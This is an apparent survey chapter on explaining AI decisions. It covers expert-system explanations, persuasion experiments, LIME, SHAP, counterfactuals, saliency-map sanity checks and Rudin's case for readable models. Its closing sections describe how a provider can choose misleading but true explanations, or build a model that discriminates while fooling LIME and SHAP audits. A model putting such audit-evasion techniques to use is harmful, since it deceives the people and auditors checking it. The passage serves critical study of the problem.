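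MYCIN's tetracycline rule fits this model well. The claim is that a patient should not have tetracycline, the datum is that he is six years old, and the warrant is the rule against prescribing it to children under 8. MYCIN could display all three. The backing (the drug permanently discolours growing teeth) and the rebuttal (a life-threatening infection may matter more than teeth) were not in the program. A trace therefore stops at the warrant, while a justification adds the backing. This would explain why auditors found justifications more convincing, since professionals asked to accept someone else's conclusion often want to know why the rule behind it is sound.

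Ye and Johnson's sample of twenty people was small, and because they simulated the system, they could not test whether explanations describe a working program faithfully. A bigger problem is that they measured how strongly auditors believed the system's conclusions, and a stronger belief helps an auditor only if the conclusion is right. Ye and Johnson expected their results to apply to other fields in which decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and "cannot be readily verified". Advice in such fields is a credence good, so users there are the least likely to find out that a convincing justification has misled them.

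Psychologists have long known that explaining why a conclusion might be true can alone raise a person's belief in it. This effect may have produced some of the agreement that researchers credited to good explanations. To separate the effect of explaining from the quality of the explanation, an experimenter has to explain wrong conclusions to some users and see whether they agree with those too.

*An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation from this line of research, gives another reason for caution. Users who received justifications rated the system more favorably on most measures. They even rated its ease of use differently, although the justifications did not change how easy it was to use. The dissertation concludes that acceptance of an expert system may depend on whether it offers justifications. That may be so, but if justifications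 can affect ratings of ease of use, then users' ratings are a poor guide to what information they got from the justifications.

Explanations other than justifications sometimes influenced users too. Gönül and colleagues describe an earlier forecasting experiment in which Lawrence and others compared a technical explanation (which method produced the forecast, and why that method) with a managerial one (what the forecast means for this series of sales figures). The technical explanation is close to a trace, and the managerial one is close to a justification. Both increased people's acceptance of the forecasts and their confidence in their decisions.

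### Who asks for an explanation, and when

In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the experiments up to then and concluded that explanations matter to users who notice an anomaly, want to learn, or lack a particular piece of knowledge they need to take part in solving the problem. A doctor notices an anomaly, for example, when she expects antibiotic B but sees antibiotic A on the screen.

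Even then, people won't read an explanation if getting it takes too much effort. Gregor and Benbasat recommended showing explanations automatically, or putting them behind a hypertext link if automatic display would get in the user's way. They advised writing explanations about the case at hand instead of in general terms. The dissertation on justifications also compared automatic explanations with optional ones, and its results indicate that even a single keystroke may affect whether a user looks at an explanation.

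Gregor and Benbasat also concluded that well-designed explanations had improved users' performance and learning, as well as making them like the system more. They expected explanations that fit Toulmin's model to be the most persuasive and to produce more trust, agreement and satisfaction. These benefits differ in kind, because users can apply what they learn from an explanation to the next case, but agreeing more with the system helps them only if it is right.

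Performance is harder to interpret when users choose whether to read explanations. Gönül and colleagues cite a finding that people who used explanations more also did better at solving a problem with the system. The explanations may have helped them, or more capable or motivated people may both use explanations more and solve more problems. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by comparing people who chose to read explanations with people who chose not to.

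*The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems* (Mao and Benbasat, 2000) analysed what people said as they worked with a financial analysis system, to see how they used its explanations. A related doctoral experiment found that experts and novices used explanations for different purposes. Compared with novices, experts asked relatively more often how the system had reached a conclusion, and relatively less often why or about its strategy.

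The largest of these experiments on expertise, published in 2006, used a working system instead of a simulation. In it, 146 insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and the rest more junior, had to make a complex judgement. While typing in the facts of the case, they could read general explanations of how different pieces of information relate to each other, which the researchers called feedforward. After the recommendation appeared, they could read feedback, which explained the result. The system also offered definitions of terms.

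The junior staff used more feedforward, definitions and other basic knowledge than the senior staff did. The senior staff more often waited for the recommendation and then looked at the feedback, and they preferred explanations of procedure. This fits Gregor and Benbasat's account. Novices have gaps in their knowledge to fill before they can do the task, while experts have their own view and want to know how the system reached a different one.

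Users in both groups were more likely to follow the recommendation when explanations were available. Experts who used feedback followed the recommendation more closely than those who did not, and the more feedback they used, the more closely they followed it. If experts were reading the feedback to check the system, one would expect them to find errors occasionally and follow the recommendation less in those cases. Perhaps the recommendation was good and the experts could see this. But adherence measures only how close they came to the system's answer, and experts who were already inclined to agree may also have read more feedback.

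### The same forecast with a longer explanation

Gönül and colleagues tested whether the form of an explanation affects acceptance. They gave 30 graphs of past data, on paper, to 116 business students at Bilkent University in Ankara. Each graph came with a forecast for the next period and a justification for it. The forecast was given both as a single number and as a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The students then wrote their own final forecasts, and the researchers counted smaller changes to the given forecast as greater acceptance.

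All the students saw the same graphs and forecasts. Only the explanations varied, in length and in how confident they sounded. Long explanations and confident ones both made students accept the forecast ranges more readily. Gönül and colleagues had thought that confident wording might instead backfire, because forecasting involves no certainties and readers might find the tone unwarranted. They cite research in which people treated an advisor's confidence as a sign of expertise, especially when they knew nothing else about the advisor.

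This experiment isolates persuasion unusually well. The forecasts were equally accurate whether the explanation was hesitant or confident, so the tone changed the students' behaviour without changing the quality of the advice. Long explanations may have given students more useful information, and the study did find that explanations with more information were more effective. A confident tone differs from length in this respect, because anyone can write confidently about a bad forecast.

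People also respond to the source of an explanation. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga showed 84 people advice with the same arguments, and the participants thought expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers. A problem also seemed easier to them when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and was written in the style of if-then rules. MYCIN displayed its rules in this style, so the format of a rule trace may have added to its credibility, regardless of the rules' content. Dijkstra later studied agreement with wrong advice in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (1999), using a theory of persuasion in which people either weigh the arguments or rely on simpler cues such as the source.

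### When more acceptance means worse decisions

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (1989), which predates most of these experiments, had already explained why acceptance is an unsafe measure. It showed that a person working with a fallible program can do worse than she would alone, even if the program by itself does better than she does. The outcome depends on whether she can recognise the cases in which she or the program is likely to be wrong. If she can't, she should either accept its advice routinely or ignore it routinely, because weighing it case by case only does harm.

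As an invented example, suppose the doctor would choose the right antibiotic for 70 of 100 patients and the software would for 80. Both are right about 60 patients, only the software is right about 20, only the doctor is right about 10, and both are wrong about the other 10.

- If she always follows the software, 80 patients get the right drug.
- If she follows it in a random half of the 30 cases in which one of them is right and the other wrong, the expected number is 60 + 10 + 5 = 75.
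- If she follows it in only 8 of the 20 cases in which it alone is right, but in all 10 in which she alone is right, the number is 68, which is worse than if she had no software.

A persuasive explanation that moved her from the second line to the first would save five patients without teaching her when to trust the software. If the software were the weaker of the two, with the 20 and the 10 swapped, the same explanation would lower the number from 75 to 70. An experiment that measured only acceptance would record the same success in both cases. The third line shows what happens if explanations are most convincing when the software is wrong.

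In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues gave people a task with a right answer. Participants judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, showed a camouflaged soldier, with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first but distrusted it after seeing it make mistakes, even if it was reliable. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, people trusted it and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

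The explanation corrected people's overreaction to a few errors by a reliable aid, but it also led them to excuse an unreliable aid's errors, which they should have taken seriously. In both cases they learned something new about the aid. The explanation was closer to disclosure than to an explanation of one output, since it covered the aid's mistakes in general. To decide better, people would also have needed to know how often the aid failed, or to recognise the slides on which it was likely to fail.

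### Trust in a shopping agent

In the 2000s the experiments moved to online shops, where programs recommended products to first-time users. This setting raised the question of whose interests a program serves. Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, built an agent that asks shoppers about their needs and then recommends a product. They divided trust into the beliefs that the agent is competent, that it is benevolent (acts in the shopper's interest), and that it has integrity (is honest and keeps to acceptable principles).

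*How* explanations, which describe the reasoning behind a recommendation, raised users' belief in the agent's competence and benevolence. *Why* explanations, which give the purpose of something the agent does, such as asking a question, raised belief in its benevolence. *Trade-off* explanations show a shopper what she gives up by insisting on something, for example that a camera with a longer zoom will cost more. They raised belief in the agent's integrity, perhaps because a salesman who volunteers the drawbacks seems honest.

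This is more informative than a single score for trust, since it suggests that users infer an agent's motives from explanations of its reasoning. Wang and Benbasat cite the literature on principals and agents and Michael Spence's work on signalling. In Spence's theory, a well-informed party can prove its quality by doing something that a worse party would find too hard to be worthwhile, as a job applicant might by earning a difficult degree. An explanation is a weak signal by this standard, because a shop that pays for a higher place in the recommendations can have its agent explain the purpose of each question as easily as an honest shop can.

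Shoppers in this experiment formed their beliefs before they had any experience of how the products turned out. A test of whether explanations inform people about an agent's benevolence would have to give some shoppers an honest agent and others a biased one, and see whether the explanations help them tell which they have. Providers have a motive to offer explanations whether their agent is honest or biased. In *Design of trustworthy online recommendation agents*, the doctoral thesis behind this research, Wang found that trust made people more willing to adopt an agent, both directly and because they thought a trusted agent more useful.

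### Books that sounded better than they were

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, found a simple way to measure whether an explanation helps a person judge what the system recommends. Users of their book recommender rated a book from the explanation alone, then rated it again after looking at its details. Similar ratings meant that the explanation had let the user judge the book accurately, while a higher first rating meant that it had oversold the book. They called this overselling promotion and contrasted it with satisfaction, meaning that the user ends up with something she likes.

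The experiment compared three styles of explanation for book recommendations. One showed how people with similar tastes had rated the book. Another listed words in the book's description that matched the user's interests, and the third listed the user's own earlier ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. Earlier research on films had found ratings by similar people to be among the most persuasive explanations, but in this experiment they led users to overestimate the books. The other two styles led to more accurate estimates.

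The ratings were accurate, but users probably overestimated the books because this kind of system recommends a book when similar people liked it, so the ratings it shows nearly always look good. They can't help a user tell the recommended books she will enjoy from those she won't. The matching words and her own past ratings differ more from book to book, and she can judge better than the program can whether she liked an earlier book for its subject or in spite of it. Later researchers avoided part of the problem by explaining items picked at random, so that an explanation could also be neutral or negative.

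The second rating was still a forecast, because people had looked at the book's details but had not read it. A later experiment with music came closer to measuring actual experience. People saw explanations, such as which of their friends liked an artist, and rated how likely they were to listen to that artist. About a week later they came back and listened. The kind of explanation had affected how much they expected to want the music, but it made no such difference once they had heard it.

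## Explaining learned models from the outside, 2016 to 2026

A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and feeds them through further layers of the same arithmetic to produce an output. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides what any of them should mean. The network therefore has no rules to print, and its equivalent of MYCIN's rule trace would be a very long list of multiplications. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, note that a modern learned model can contain millions of interconnected variables, and that it is extremely hard to explain them in a form a layperson can reason about.

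Researchers therefore studied how a model's output depends on its input, and mostly did not examine the steps in between. Lundberg and Lee observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that a simple model is its own best explanation, whereas a complex one needs a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it. The post hoc methods that came into wide use after 2016 mainly address one of the doctor's four questions, why the system gave this output for this patient, and none of them calculates how likely the output is to be right.

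### LIME fits a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs nothing from a model except its outputs, so it works on any kind. To explain why a model put a message in the category "atheism", LIME takes four steps:

1. It describes the message by listing which words are present.
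2. It deletes words at random to make thousands of variants, and runs the model on each.
3. It gives more weight to the variants that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few words.

The explanation is the set of weights in that sum, which are positive for words that counted towards "atheism" and negative for words that counted against it. LIME is therefore a feature attribution method, meaning that it scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

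In symbols, f is the model and x is the case. From a class of simple models, LIME picks the model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, and in practice it is a cap on the number of words. L measures how badly g matches f near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the variants z, and z′ is the list of words present in z. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

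Ribeiro and colleagues showed that such explanations can expose a bad model. One of their classifiers sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training messages, nearly all of them about atheism. Its accuracy was only 57% on web pages from elsewhere. A version without many of these accidental clues scored lower on the original test but reached 69% on the web pages. Non-experts recruited online could usually pick the better classifier by comparing explanations.

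In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanation was true, since the researchers had planted the flaw themselves, and it told most participants something new and improved their judgement of the model. The flaw was easy to recognise because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, but a doctor who learns that her software relied on a particular blood protein may have no idea whether that is a flaw or a discovery.

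LIME's explanations are only as accurate as the simple model's fit to the original model. Suppose a model's risk score rises gently as body temperature drops below 37 °C and steeply as temperature climbs above it. For a patient at 36.5 °C, a line fitted to very close variants slopes downward, so a higher temperature appears to lower the risk. A line fitted to a wider range of variants includes the steep side and slopes upward. The sign of the explanation depends on σ, which has to be chosen beforehand. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the case, and suggested showing users an estimate of the fit. When they tested LIME on models that used at most ten features, it recovered over 90% of those features, but such small models are also the easiest to approximate.

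Because LIME draws its variants at random, two runs on the same case can also give different weights, and features with similar weights may swap ranks. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Drawing more variants reduces the sampling noise but doesn't determine which σ is right.

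### SHAP divides the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which divides a model's output among its features using a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 1 on income and payment record. The expected score is 0.2, the average over applicants, when neither feature is known. For one applicant, it is 0.5 given only her income, 0.4 given only her payment record, and 0.9 given both.

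Income's share of the rise from 0.2 to 0.9 depends on the order in which the features are added. If income comes first, it adds 0.3 and the payment record adds the remaining 0.4. If the payment record comes first, it adds 0.2 and income adds 0.5. SHAP averages over the two orders, so income gets (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4 and the payment record gets (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. The two shares add up to 0.7, the full rise.

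For n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always 1/2.

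Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP's is the only additive division with three properties. The shares add up to the model's output (counting the starting value of 0.2), an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee these properties. But the same kind of fitting produces SHAP's shares if it weights the variants with values derived from the Shapley formula.

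The theorem identifies a fair division, but a user may want to know how the score would change without one of the inputs. In the loan example, leaving out income would lower the expected score from 0.9 to 0.4, a loss of 0.5, although income's SHAP share is 0.4. The two figures differ because income and payment record together add 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits this bonus equally between them. Another model might give an expected score of 0.6 for income alone, 0.5 for payment record alone and 0.9 for both. It would produce the same shares, 0.4 for income and 0.3 for payment record, with no bonus. An applicant who saw only the shares couldn't tell which model had scored her.

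SHAP's shares are also hard to calculate. Thirty features can form over a billion sets, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in general. Practical versions use samples and often assume that features are independent. They fill in an unknown feature with values from other applicants, even if these don't fit the known ones. The explanation for a 19-year-old may therefore depend partly on the model's score for a 19-year-old with a thirty-year payment record. Another version of SHAP takes correlations between features into account, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that this version can give a large share to a completely irrelevant feature.

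### Counterfactuals describe what would have changed the answer

The doctor often wants to know why the software chose A and not B. A counterfactual explanation answers this by describing a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a lender that rejects a person with an income of £30,000 but would have approved the loan at £45,000. The general form of the explanation is that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible.

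Unlike a LIME explanation, a counterfactual can be exactly true without approximating the model or describing its internals. Anyone with access to the model can check it by entering £45,000 and seeing whether the answer changes. Counterfactuals resemble MYCIN's answers about why it had ruled out streptococcus. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023) lists "Why didn't it do z?" among the questions that lead users to want an explanation. It describes contrasts as useful for learning a system's limits, though perhaps only for people who already know how the system typically behaves.

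But usually many different changes would alter the outcome. If a model uses 20 yes-or-no facts and no single change alters the outcome, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to try, and dozens of them may work. Which one is smallest depends on how you measure. A raise of £15,000 changes one variable by a lot, while a raise of £5,000 and the repayment of a credit card debt change two variables by less. Wachter and colleagues don't recommend one measure for all cases. They often prefer to give people several different counterfactuals, chosen with attention to what a person can change, which excludes age, for example.

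Assuming that everything else stays the same also causes problems for anyone who wants to act on the explanation. An applicant may need a new job to earn £45,000, and a model that considers time in the current job could then turn her down because she has only just started. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports that researchers still frequently look for the counterfactual that changes the fewest features, and that the results often describe changes people can't make or aren't persuaded to make.

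The doctor's counterfactual might be that the software would have recommended B if the kidney test had been normal. She learns that the recommendation depends on the test, but not why it should. MYCIN's rules also left out the reasons, but Clancey could at least ask the experts who wrote them.

### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

When the input is an image, the explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much a category's score would change with a tiny change in each pixel. Among the refinements, SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional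 layer and gives a coarser map.

A map that highlights the outline of a bird looks convincing because people also recognise birds by their outlines. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map each time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes can't be showing what the trained network was doing. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network to memorise the wrong answers. They argued that if an explanation stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it doesn't explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

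The gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that methods that failed had done well on other measures of quality.

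Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, partly because the method multiplies gradients by the image itself. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the category, had become unrelated to the original ones almost at once. A radiologist might easily mistake such a map for one from a functioning model.

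*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the test's result depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, which makes their maps similar. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. This weakens the verdict on Guided Backpropagation but not the case for testing, and researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an image classifier built to show which patches of an image it uses, reports that its maps changed greatly under randomisation and takes this as a sign that they show what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

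### Methods that disagree about the same case

A user who compares several of these methods may find that they disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used the methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

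The researchers then compared six methods, which were LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients. Their measures included the fraction of top features that two explanations shared, and whether those features were in the same order. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. A commercial tool called COMPAS had rated their risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of features were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods shared more of their top five features than these correlations might suggest, but that measure could not fall below 0.6, because any two lists of five out of seven features have at least three in common.

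With news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. With photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches or pixels. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods had almost no correlation on single pixels (0.001).

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they calculate different things. For example, a simple model might score applicants by adding twice their income to their payment record, each measured from the average. Suppose an applicant has average income and a payment record 3 units above average. The gradient ranks income first, since a one-unit change in income has twice the effect of a one-unit change in payment record. SHAP gives income a share of 0 and the payment record 3, since only the payment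 record sets her apart from the average applicant. Both are true of the model. A user who wants to raise her score needs the gradient, and one who wants to know why it is above average needs SHAP, but she can't tell which she has from a chart labelled "feature importance".

Data scientists seem to have had trouble with this too. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of responses indicated that they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The study also cites work showing that providers can manipulate such explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training the model so that explanation methods agree on it, with a setting for how much agreement to aim for. This spares users the confusion, but two methods can agree on an explanation that doesn't help with the user's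 question.

### What the shares cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for many questions, no amount of care in reading the shares will help. They considered a user who wants to know how a model behaves near one case, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise this applicant's score, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

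- It is *complete*, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output over some baseline, such as the training data.
- It is *linear*, meaning that if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

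A model with a single feature shows the source of the problem. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, and an applicant gets 0.7 when the average is 0.5. Completeness fixes income's share at 0.2, the difference between her score and the average, whether a little more income would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The proof extends this to models with more features. For any behaviour near the case and any share, there is a model that has both, because one can adjust the model's behaviour far from the case until the average gives that share. Two models can therefore produce identical explanations even if a small increase in a feature would raise the score in one and lower it in the other.

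The formal result is about a user who tests a hypothesis, such as "the score rises with income", by looking only at the attributions. *Specificity* is the probability that she keeps the hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that she rejects it when it is false, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the explanation and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

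Two assumptions are necessary. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline data must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

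The theorem concerns guarantees for all models in a class, so explanations might be more reliable for the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the explanations with the effects of changing the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data. On images every method was near chance, although those tests concerned single pixels, which few users want to know about.

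*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, but proves that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features can't. Bilodeau and colleagues also leave several possibilities open. If the model is linear, all the methods recover its behaviour. If the user asks about a small enough change, the gradient is always right. For larger changes, the user can change the input and run the model again. In their example of a watermark covering ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect an influence over 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, but a doctor who wants to know whether one test result made the difference might need only a few, if her software let her edit the input.

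### Rudin's case for models people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concluded that people should not try to explain opaque models used for such decisions, but should replace them with models simple enough to read. Her main example is a replacement for COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced this model from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

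- If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The CORELS rule list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on these defendants. CORELS searches for the list that minimises the fraction of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the list gets another rule only if that rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

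A judge can easily see that these rules ignore how serious the current crime is, and can take that into account. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If a clerk mistypes 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on the same data. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. She has worked on many applications in health care, criminal justice and finance without finding a high-stakes one that needed an opaque model.

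Rudin also argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", since an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. An explanation can reproduce the model's outputs while using different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this may be a mistake, because race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that used those but not race could produce the same pattern. A saliency map may leave out nearly everything about how the model classified an image. In one of her illustrations, the maps for why a picture shows a husky and why it shows a flute are essentially the same.

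The argument from error is strong against explanations that stand in for the whole model, such as ProPublica's. It doesn't apply to a single true statement about the model, such as a correct counterfactual. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason, which is that they don't help a person combine the model's output with facts the model lacks. She also says that people who can't trust the explanations can't trust the model, but a hospital can have good reason to rely on a model it has tested on thousands of patients, even if no one can explain it.

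Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of data with meaningful columns, and nobody has a short list of rules that can replace a large language model. Krishna and colleagues observe that deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy than simpler models. Rudin grants that these networks have brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into them.

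A readable model may also leave its users without the reasons they need. The three rules for predicting arrests are a rule trace with no justification, much like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, so a judge can't learn from them why 20 is the limit. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes.

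Rudin proposed banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A weaker alternative would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter form of the ban, in which the company must prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that this would keep opaque models out of nearly all high-stakes decisions. That seems likely, since it is much harder to prove that no such model exists than to fail to find one. The weaker proposal would let buyers see how much accuracy they gain by using a model they can't read, which they can rarely do now.

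### Who uses these explanations now

Rudin mentions a network that learned to read the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. She says even a post hoc explanation would have exposed this flaw, which is of the same kind as the snow behind the wolves. These methods have mainly helped developers who look for such flaws. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a 2020 survey that found organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and didn't show them to users. Hoffman and colleagues thought the displays did more to justify systems to other computer scientists than to explain them to anyone else.

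Kenny and colleagues list five purposes for which explanations have proved most useful: improving a model, helping people rely on it appropriately, advising people on how to get a different decision, teaching, and keeping users engaged. Even for improving a model, attributions may not be enough. In one study they describe, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a model by changing its training data. Those who saw SHAP scores, simplified rules and information about the data did best, followed by those who saw only the information about the data, and then those who saw only the scores and rules.

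Researchers still have not agreed on how to tell a good explanation method from a bad one. Kenny and colleagues say that because experiments with people are slow and expensive, most studies use substitute measures that reveal little about whether an explanation is useful. They tested whether language models could stand in for human participants. On the task of improving a model, 12 of 14 language models tended to rank the types of explanation similarly to the ranking from healthcare professionals' results, but only five did so reliably enough to rule out chance.

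*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measured how much an explanation could help an ideal decision-maker who saw nothing else. Its example was a doctor deciding on a biopsy with the help of a model that reads chest X-rays. The paper compared LIME and SHAP with two explanations that each show another patient, either the most similar one with the same prediction or the most similar one with a different prediction. Both of these examples gave more information about whether the disease was present than LIME or SHAP did. All four explanations gave much less than the data of the patient being diagnosed.

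## Explainers with interests of their own, and legal duties to explain, 2018 to 2026

Most research on post hoc explanations assumes that whoever runs the method wants to find out how the model works. But if the true explanation for a loan refusal would help the applicant challenge it, the bank is better off giving her one she can't dispute. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a situation adversarial if the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. A developer looking for bugs in her own model is in a cooperative situation.

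Economists argue that sellers might be honest anyway if buyers can verify quality and disclosure costs nothing. The best seller will disclose. Buyers then take silence as a sign of low quality, so the next best seller has to disclose too, and so on down to the worst. Erlei and colleagues point out that this process often stops partway in practice. With explanations it may not even start, because an applicant can't verify why a model refused her. An honest bank therefore can't distinguish itself from a dishonest one by explaining honestly.

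### Choosing among true explanations

A bank can mislead an applicant without telling her anything false. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods can produce different explanations of the same refusal, and the bank chooses which to use. It also chooses the method's settings and, for SHAP, the reference data (the people the applicant is compared with).

Suppose a lender's model gives everyone 0.2 points, plus 0.3 for a favoured postcode and 0.4 for a high income. Half of all applicants live in a favoured postcode, and half of the people in every postcode have a high income. An applicant with neither advantage scores 0.2, while the average for all applicants is 0.55. SHAP divides her shortfall into 0.15 for her postcode and 0.2 for her income. If the lender compares her only with people from unfavoured postcodes, the average is 0.4, and SHAP attributes 0.2 to her income and nothing to her postcode,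 because everyone in the comparison also has an unfavoured postcode. Both calculations are correct, but if postcode correlates with ethnicity, only the first would make her suspicious. Bordt and colleagues demonstrate the effect on an invented dataset with two groups, where changing the reference data moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

The choice of model also affects the explanation. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP explained their predictions differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. On German credit data with 20 features, a common kind of opaque model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision.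 An auditor who suspected a bank of choosing its model for its explanations would have trouble proving it, because the bank could cite the model's accuracy as the reason.

### A model that behaves well under examination

A dishonest provider could design a model to make explanation methods give misleading results. LIME and SHAP query a model about artificial variants of a case, many of which don't resemble any real person. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a provider can exploit this difference with a model that discriminates against real people but judges the artificial variants on harmless grounds. The resulting explanations looked harmless too.

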